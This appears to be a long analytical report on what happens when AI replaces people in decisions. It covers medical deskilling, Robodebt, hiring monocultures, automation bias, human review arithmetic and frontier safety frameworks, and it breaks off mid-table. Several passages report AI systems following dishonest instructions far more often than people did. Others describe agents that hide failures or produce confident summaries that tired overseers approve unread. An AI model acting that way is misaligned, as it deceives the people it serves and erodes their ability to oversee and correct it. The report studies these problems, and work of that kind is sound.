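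As with the moral skills that concern Vallor, an error-free tool might speed up this loss. The harm would then come when the tool was unavailable. Suppose doctors perform 10,000 colonoscopies and the tool fails during 200 of them. If their unaided detection rate has fallen by 6 points, they will miss adenomas in 12 patients that they would once have found. If the tool raises detection by 8.1 points in the other 9,800, doctors will find adenomas in about 790 more patients. That gain would disappear if doctors with the tool did no better than they had before it arrived, as the Polish figures might suggest.

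In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice at one part of a task need not be harmful if doctors redirect their attention to other parts. They recommend that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be audited separately. A hospital that does this can use the AI while maintaining its doctors' skills, so the loss of skill is usually a reason to schedule practice rather than to leave the whole task with people.

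### Who refuses a wrongful instruction?

An employer who wants something dishonest done has to do it personally or find someone willing. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested what happens when a machine does it instead. Their 13 studies, published in *Nature* in 2025, had more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine report it for them:

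| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported it themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose whether to train the machine on honest or dishonest players' reports | About half |
| They set a goal for the machine on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

The less explicitly participants had to ask for a lie, the more of them cheated. For example, someone who moved a dial towards "maximize profit" never had to decide which die roll to misreport.

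Much of this temptation may come from delegating itself, whether to a person or a machine. The researchers found only some evidence that participants asked for more dishonesty when they wrote instructions in their own words for a language model than when they wrote them for a person. A sales manager who sets staff an impossible target and doesn't ask how they met it acts much like a participant who moves the dial.

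The bigger difference was in how often the agents followed dishonest instructions. The researchers gave the writers' instructions to GPT-4 and to human agents, who could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. In the die-roll task, people carried out 42% of the fully dishonest instructions, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a second task, which involved under-reporting income for tax, people carried out 26% and GPT-4 carried out 61%.

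These differences matter more when a dishonest scheme needs several people. If it needs five employees and each would independently comply 42% of the time, all five will comply only about 1.3% of the time. If one model does all five jobs and treats them alike, the scheme may go ahead 93% of the time. Real employees fear for their jobs and take cues from each other, so all five would comply more often than 1.3% of the time. But one employee who refuses or tells a journalist can stop a scheme.

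The models in these studies, which also included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The stakes were also small, and a model that will fake a die roll may still refuse to help with a serious fraud. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was an explicit ban on cheating, written into the user's prompt. That could help an honest company whose staff set goals carelessly, but someone who wants the model to cheat will not add the ban.

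A model that made no errors would still cheat whenever someone asked, if its task were only to follow instructions. If its task included refusing wrongful instructions, it would never cheat, but someone would have to decide in advance which instructions were wrongful. In practice that would often be the company that trained the model. When a thousand clerks do the work, each follows their own conscience, and some of them will refuse things they ought to do, such as issuing a marriage licence to a couple they disapprove of. Replacing them with one model prevents that kind of refusal, but it also means that if the company misjudges which instructions are wrongful, there will be no clerks to object.

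### What happens when everyone makes the same mistake?

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. The employers may screen applications separately, making unrelated mistakes, or they may all use the same model:

| | Separate screening | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 600 | 600 |
| People wrongly rejected by all three | 8 | 200 |

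The error rate is the same in both columns, so an accuracy test would show no difference. But almost everyone gets a fair hearing somewhere with separate screening, while 200 people never do with a shared model. Researchers call the widespread use of one model, or of very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in real applications, using data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers using online games. The company reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days, so one poor result could count against someone for most of a year. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software did not recommend 4% for any of them, more than would happen by chance. In a simulation, applicants needed to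 submit 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Some of these people may have been poor candidates whom separate recruiters would also have rejected. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that repeated rejections were no more common than chance would predict. But those researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. The pymetrics data therefore show convincingly that rejections were correlated, but not how many were mistakes.

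*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

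Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. Buying models from different suppliers may therefore protect applicants much less than one would expect.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have exaggerated the danger of exclusion. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not employers share a model. An applicant who comes second at the first employer may well get the next job, because the person who came first is no longer available. Sharing a model changes who goes without a job, but there is no general reason to expect it to change how many do.

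This reply works well where the number of places is fixed, but less well for loans, because banks can lend to everyone who meets their standards. If every bank adopts a model that wrongly rejects the same 5% of sound borrowers, those borrowers get no loans, and nobody else necessarily gains one as a result. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) includes loans among its examples and concludes that applying elsewhere protects people far less when errors are correlated than when they are independent.

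Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a shared model wastes information. Raghavan had made a related point with Jon Kleinberg in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Each employer may do better by switching to a more accurate algorithm, yet if all of them switch to the same one, they can end up with worse staff overall. An employer judging separately may notice a good applicant whom another overlooked, but that chance is lost when they share a ranking. Combining several models into one could recover some of the lost information, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

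If the shared model made no errors, a second look would add nothing, but correlated rejections could still increase. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. This was partly because the models had developed a bias against older applicants, but also because they had become better at choosing applicants by their skills and experience, so they agreed more often.

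Perfect models would presumably agree on every applicant. Today, a weak applicant sometimes gets a job because a recruiter misjudges them, and may then learn to do it well. Perfect models would end these mistakes, which would help the stronger applicants who now lose jobs to weaker ones but hurt people who are always just below the line. Any objection to this is about how a society should treat its least employable members, and it would apply equally to perfect human recruiters.

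### Robodebt and Michigan's fraud accusations

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover money it believed it had overpaid to people on benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. If the figures did not match, it automatically raised a debt, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* describes.

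For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop working and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The student's income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The scheme would wrongly treat the student as having hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by the writer of an expert report for the official inquiry, notes that students and people without standard full-time hours were especially unlikely to earn the same amount all year.

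Australia had long used algorithms to match welfare records with tax records. Robodebt differed because it lacked human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. A mismatch had once prompted staff to investigate. Under Robodebt it was enough to create a debt, and the recipient had to prove the government wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

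The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people under its Robodebt scheme, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

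People could challenge their debts in principle, but the letters did not explain how the government had calculated them, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out. Those who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the government kept using income averaging even though numerous tribunal decisions rejected it. Each ruling corrected one person's debt but left the formula in place for everyone else. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but kept raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The right to contest individual decisions did little good while nobody with authority over the formula was willing to change it.

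Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, checked claims for discrepancies and sent questionnaires to the claimants concerned. If they did not reply in time, it could find them guilty of fraud without any staff member looking at the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

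The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and found that 85% of the about 40,000 made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, although the two groups probably differed in other ways too. But 44% is still a terrible error rate for fraud findings, so having staff somewhere in the process was clearly not enough.

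These are the most serious known cases of harm from removing people, but they are weak evidence that replacing people with capable AI models would do the same harm. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". It applied an unlawful formula that a competent clerk could have seen was wrong for the student in the example. Today's models could read the student's payslips and work out the income for each fortnight. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee, and blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do.

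The two scandals are also a biased sample, because governments don't hold inquiries into automated systems that pay people the right amount. And we can't tell from either one how many false debts the same agencies would have raised if staff had handled every case under the same rules.

Still, a better model would not have fixed everything. Officials chose income averaging and kept using it, and the Royal Commission heard that some of them ignored serious questions about whether it was legal. So people at the top could have refused but didn't. If they had told a highly capable model to apply the formula, the result would have depended on whether the model refused. Automation also let them apply the formula to hundreds of thousands of people. If the department had needed to investigate each case by hand, it would have harmed fewer people before a court stopped it.

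The scheme also shows that whether a machine made errors depends on which task it is judged on. The computer presumably divided by 26 correctly every time, but it still produced the false debts because it was perfect at averaging incomes and dreadful at working out what each person owed. A model that worked out debts perfectly would have raised none of the false ones and removed most of the need for appeals. But the government would have needed a way to find out that the model was perfect, and successful appeals are one of the main ways an agency learns that its system is wrong. People with genuine debts would also still have wanted someone to explain those debts.

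### Exceptions, and the wish to be heard

Officials sometimes depart from a rule because it produces an absurd result. Suppose claimants must return a form within 14 days, and one is in a coma the whole time. A sensible clerk would accept the form late. Robodebt could not have made such an exception. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission called it "extremely rigid" and described it as a set of business rules that could not go beyond specific, defined actions.

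Simple software is rigid in this way, but language models are not necessarily. A model that reads the hospital's letter could accept the late form too, and unlike the clerk it would have time to read every letter. If it made no errors, it would make every exception the people who wrote the rule would have wanted. The only thing missing would be mercy, if Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right that it has to come from someone entitled to punish.

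An organisation also learns about its rules from the exceptions it makes. A clerk who has accepted forty late forms from hospital patients may suggest that a manager change the deadline. A model could count such cases more reliably than a clerk, but someone would have to ask for the count and read it. An agency that automates the exceptions and removes the clerks may keep a bad rule for years because nobody gets frustrated making exceptions to it any more.

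A better model may not satisfy people's wish to be heard. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set participants a work target. Some participants could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, when it could no longer affect the target, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. People seem to value being heard partly for its own sake, although the experiment did not test whether being heard by a machine would have the same effect.

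In the debate about hiring algorithms, the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that applicants had a chance at a job only if a person considered their application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that human consideration might be good in itself, but think it will often be worth little to an applicant who doesn't get the job and never learns that anyone read the application.

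Hedden and Raghavan are right about the unseen reader. If a recruiter glances at a CV and rejects it, the applicant receives the same email as if software had rejected it. To be heard, the applicant must say something and be able to tell that a person has understood it. Requiring a person to review decisions behind the scenes may catch errors, but it doesn't satisfy the wish to be heard. A telephone call with an official might, even if a model had made the decision.

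Even a model that made no errors would not satisfy people's wish to be heard. Someone who does owe the government money may still want to explain how it happened to a person who can understand what it is like to be short of rent. Letting people speak to an official on request costs much less than having officials make every decision, because many of those affected will never ask. The official would need the power to change at least some outcomes, such as the size of the repayments, or callers would soon realize that the conversation was only for show.

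## Does keeping a person in the loop make outcomes better?

An official on the telephone can give people a hearing, but most rules that require a person in a decision expect that person to catch the machine's mistakes. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, notes that this approach assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

Whether a person improves outcomes also depends on the comparison. A doctor who uses a model may do better than the same doctor without it, yet worse than the model alone. For a hospital that will employ the doctor anyway, the first result is enough to justify using the model. But a government that requires a doctor for the sake of accuracy needs evidence that the doctor and model together do better than the model alone.

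### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the first kind of mistake. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Beside each scan they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

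| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment is good evidence that suggestions sway experts, but its percentages may not apply in hospitals, because the AI product was imaginary and few hospitals would keep software that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans.

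Training does not seem to fully prevent AI errors from misleading people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

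Those scores average all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each. But the comparison group had correct advice, so the trial does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study that suggests it is, in which wrong recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below what they achieved unaided. The review also reports that people defer to the machine more when its output is harder to check.

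Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether doctors who had a chatbot's help adopted its text. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. This suggests that the doctors did not just copy the chatbot, but the trial did not plant errors, so it provides little evidence of how many a doctor would catch.

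### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

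| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | +0.19 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably isn't.

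Two of the tasks came from the same experiment, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

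The results varied widely between experiments, and researchers may have chosen tasks unlike those in real workplaces. Most of the experiments also predate capable language models. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so the most important finding for today is probably that when the AI was better than the person, combining the two tended to be less accurate than using the AI alone.

Most trials with language models have had similar results. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says such results contradict a basic belief of medical informatics, that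 a person and a computer together will outperform either alone.

One explanation was that the physicians did not know how to use the model well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 that analyses a case, compares its analysis with the physician's and comments on where they disagree. They tested it on 70 American physicians, using the same cases as the 2024 trial. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after giving their own answers, and 85% when they saw its answers first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

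Better design therefore closed most of the gap that the earlier trial had found. But physicians working with the AI did not do detectably better than the AI alone, and the AI sometimes misled them. Among physicians who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. The trial was too small to rule out modest differences between the groups, and it used GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models.

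### The Microsoft study

The gap between doctors and AI on hard diagnoses has become very large. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft AI presented the same day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It has a language model act as a panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask about a patient and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive.

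Microsoft's diagnostic system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The gap was smaller in another 2026 study, where an OpenAI model gave the right or nearly right diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, as Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports.

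The Microsoft test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, because the system has to work out what it needs to know. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, says in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that no patient ever came to him "with a nice summary". Yet a simulated case still leaves out a good deal:

- Somebody has already examined the patient and recorded the findings. Real patients forget symptoms or are too embarrassed to mention them, and a doctor may notice something in the way they walk into the room.
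- The journal's cases are chosen for being unusual and confusing. Most people in a waiting room have something common, so a system that excels at rare diseases might order tests they do not need.
- The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would refer many of these patients to specialists.
- The simulation ends with a diagnosis. It does not show whether the patient would accept the treatment or recover.

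Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The study should answer some of these doubts, but Microsoft has not given a start date.

The physicians in the published comparison worked without the system's help, so the study does not show how well they would have reviewed its diagnoses. Checking a diagnosis can be easier than making one, so even someone who solves 36% of cases may be able to spot some of the 17% that the system gets wrong. For example, a doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that the patient lacks its defining symptom. The value of the review depends on how often the doctor catches the system's errors and how often the doctor overrules it when it is right.

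### When does review improve accuracy?

Let *e* be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the share of those errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it consists of the errors the reviewer misses and the errors the reviewer introduces:

error rate with review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

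Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors (*e* × *c*) than they introduce ((1 − *e*) × *w*). It has no net effect when the model's error rate, *e*, is *w* / (*c* + *w*), and it adds errors overall when *e* is lower than that.

As an invented example, a careful reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides only 0.5% of correct outputs. The break-even error rate is then about 1.2%. In 100,000 cases the results would be:

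| Model's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 485 | 2,285 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 495 | 1,095 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 40 | 500 | 560 |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows. Review becomes harmful as the model improves because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more chances to make a correct output wrong.

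Reviewers in experiments have been much less careful than this one. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught 45.5% of the wrong suggestions, but they also gave a wrong rating to 17.7% of the scans where the suggestion was right. At those rates, they would improve results only if the software was wrong more than 28% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is 51%. Some of the wrong ratings were probably small disagreements on a graded scale, so both thresholds may be too high.

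The formula also helps explain the results for birds and hotel reviews. On birds, participants raised accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. On hotel reviews, they lowered accuracy from the AI's 73% to 69%. If they corrected 40% of its mistakes there, they must also have overridden about a fifth of its correct answers.

In practice *c* and *w* will change as models improve. Reviewers who rarely see an error will trust the model more, so they will override fewer correct outputs but also catch fewer wrong ones. A reviewer who approves everything has no effect on accuracy but must still be paid. If the model errs 1% of the time, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer must be more than 999 times as likely.

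One kind of mistake is often worse than the other, but the calculation so far counts them equally. When software clears scans as free of cancer, its mistakes are missed cancers, while a reviewer who wrongly overrides it only causes an unnecessary test. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the first reviewer's break-even error rate drops from 1.2% to about 0.06%, or one missed cancer in 1,600 cleared scans, so review would be worthwhile even with a very good model.

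The harms are reversed when the reviewer checks scans that the software has flagged as suspicious. A wrong override then means a missed cancer, and the break-even rate rises to 20%. The software's error rate on flagged scans can exceed that rate, because false alarms are common in screening. They made up 27% of the referrals in the trial of the eye-disease system. California's rule for health insurers lets software approve treatment but not refuse it, so people review the decisions where a software error would do more harm.

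As models improve, having people review every output will need a justification other than average accuracy, unless reviewers get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones just as quickly. The justification could be that certain errors are severe, that someone must answer for the decision, or that a person might refuse a wrongful instruction. People may also be needed to notice when the model has become less accurate, for instance because a hospital has bought a new scanner, but checking a random sample would usually reveal that.

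### Do oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, while others demand "meaningful" human review. The argument goes as follows:

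1. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms reliably.
2. Most of the research suggests that they cannot.
3. So the policies do little to prevent the harms that prompted them.
4. But they make it acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms, since a person appears to be in control.
5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the front-line employee who approved the decision.

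The evidence supports the second step well, at least for catching errors in individual cases. The fourth is harder to establish, because it concerns what agencies would have done without the policies. Some might have abandoned a dubious algorithm, but others might have used it with nobody checking. In Michigan's unemployment scandal, fraud findings that involved staff were wrong far less often than those the computer made alone. The British employers who believed their managers were making the hiring decisions better illustrate Green's point, because having a manager in the process gave them a reason not to provide the safeguards that automated decisions require.

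Green would let a government agency use an algorithm for important decisions only if the agency first justified in writing why the algorithm is suitable and gave evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The agency would then have to publish the justification and wait for democratic approval. Green says agencies should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person overseeing it.

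This is a sensible order of questions, since a reviewer who can reject individual bad scores has no power to remove a bad scoring system. But written justifications can also become a formality. An agency that wants an algorithm can pick the most flattering study of its reviewers, and few members of the public will read the report. The proposal would work best if it required agencies to measure how many errors their own staff catch.

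### Does overseeing AI agents wear down the overseer?

Green wrote about algorithms that produce a single score for an official to consider. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, and the person overseeing it has to follow along as it works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing agents erodes the abilities needed to do it.

When an agent keeps asking for permission, its user starts clicking "approve" without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Users also follow the agent's reasoning less closely because there is too much of it, and they lose practice at the underlying task. They get worse at recognising a bad plan while the agent gets more freedom to carry one out.

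Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could make itself worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. Later users would then see even less of what they need to judge.

The claim about fatigue has good support from decades of research on people monitoring machines. The evidence for lost skill is thinner, as the colonoscopy studies showed, and Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop only as a possibility. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions. That difference is real, but users may still adapt in time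 by learning which actions deserve attention.

They answer another objection, that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, by saying that nobody has demonstrated this and that laws require oversight now. The legal point is weak, because a law can require something useless. The point about missing evidence is stronger, because the break-even calculation depends on knowing the model's error rate, and an agent that conceals its failures makes that rate look lower than it is.

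Their remedies fall to both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. They include:

- Committing first: the overseer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- Gating: the agent stops before a consequential action, such as deleting files, and may offer alternatives instead of one proposal to accept or reject.
- Batch review: the agent completes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, so that it interrupts less often.
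- Planted errors: the organisation inserts known mistakes into the agent's output. An overseer who misses them takes a break, changes task or retrains.
- Breaks, rotation and regular practice at doing the task without AI.
- Incentives: the overseer does not benefit from approving the work and has no target for how much to approve.

Planted errors are particularly valuable because they measure *c*, the share of errors the overseer catches. Airports already use them, projecting images of fake weapons onto the screens of staff who check luggage. A precise estimate takes many planted errors, though. If an overseer catches 20 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 26% and 54%. The organisation would also have to recheck a sample of overrides to estimate *w*.

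Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down. Careful review also takes time. If reviewing an output properly takes two minutes, reviewing 100,000 takes about 3,300 hours. At an error rate of 3%, the careful reviewer in the earlier example would spend nearly five hours for each error prevented, and some organisations could save more people by using that time for other work.

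### Using reviewers where they help

Most of these difficulties come from having people review everything. An organisation can instead send them only the cases where the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose a government department's model refuses 100,000 benefit claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 600 of those errors are among the 5,000 refusals the model is least certain about. If the careful reviewer checks only those 5,000, they correct 240 errors and introduce 22 new ones, which leaves 782. Reviewing all the refusals would leave 1,095.

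This depends on the model being uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. Errors it makes confidently won't be sent to a person, and those may include the strangest and most harmful ones, so the department should also check some refusals at random. There is also little direct evidence. Of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, only three divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

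Another proposal, the first remedy listed by Mitchell and colleagues, is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer, so that it doesn't shape theirs. But physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did no better overall when they answered first, and on the final diagnosis and next steps they scored 8.9 points lower than those who saw the AI's answers first. The AI was usually right, so being swayed by it usually helped. Answering first should help when the AI is wrong, but the trial included no planted errors to test that.

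The trial also found that doctors' answers influenced the AI. When physicians entered their own answers first, the AI's list of diagnoses included all of theirs in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it didn't see them. A second opinion that repeats the first is worth little, so the model should receive the case without the doctor's answer. Even if having doctors answer first does not improve accuracy, it keeps them in practice and leaves a record of how good they are without help.

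A more radical reply is to automate the decision fully and let people appeal to a human. Appeals also concentrate errors, because people who know they have been treated wrongly are more likely to complain. If half of the 1,000 wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 5% of the others, officials will hear 5,450 appeals, of which 9% are justified. With the same rates of catching and introducing errors, the four arrangements compare like this:

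| Arrangement | Cases a person reviews | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review of every refusal | 100,000 | 1,095 |
| Review of the least certain refusals | 5,000 | 782 |
| Appeals only | 5,450 | 825 |

Officials who hear appeals would probably catch more than 40% of the errors, since the claimant can point out what the model got wrong. But in this example, 500 of the wrongly refused claimants never appeal, and they may well be the people who are ill or cannot write a good letter. Green notes that people affected by automated decisions often aren't notified and have no real way to inspect or challenge the decisions, which would increase the number who never appeal.

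Appeals also work only for errors that the victim can recognise. A claimant notices a missing payment, but a patient whom software has wrongly cleared of cancer has no reason to complain until symptoms appear. Having a doctor check selected scans beforehand protects such patients better than a right to a human decision afterwards.

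## Do safety evaluations that measure capability miss the harms of removing people?

A government department choosing between human reviewers, appeals and full automation needs figures from its own offices, such as how often its staff catch the model's errors. The company that built the model cannot supply them. AI companies test their models at length before release, but many of those tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, usually outside the setting where people will use it.

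### A test, a threshold and a safeguard

AI companies use capability evaluations partly to decide how much protection a model needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies and shows that most identify capability levels that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards when a model reaches one of them.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 is a good example. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first works out how a capability could lead to severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It then sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected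 systems with no human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs safeguards during development, and it has committed to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI ran more tests and concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. The model therefore needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

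The tests changed what OpenAI had to do before release, but they measured how well Astra could attack computer systems. They would not have shown what happens to applicants or loan officers if a bank lets Astra make its lending decisions.

### Which risks do the companies test for?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) work in broadly the same way, although Anthropic now relies more on written arguments for safety than on fixed tests. The three companies set thresholds for similar risks:

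| Company | Risks with a capability threshold |
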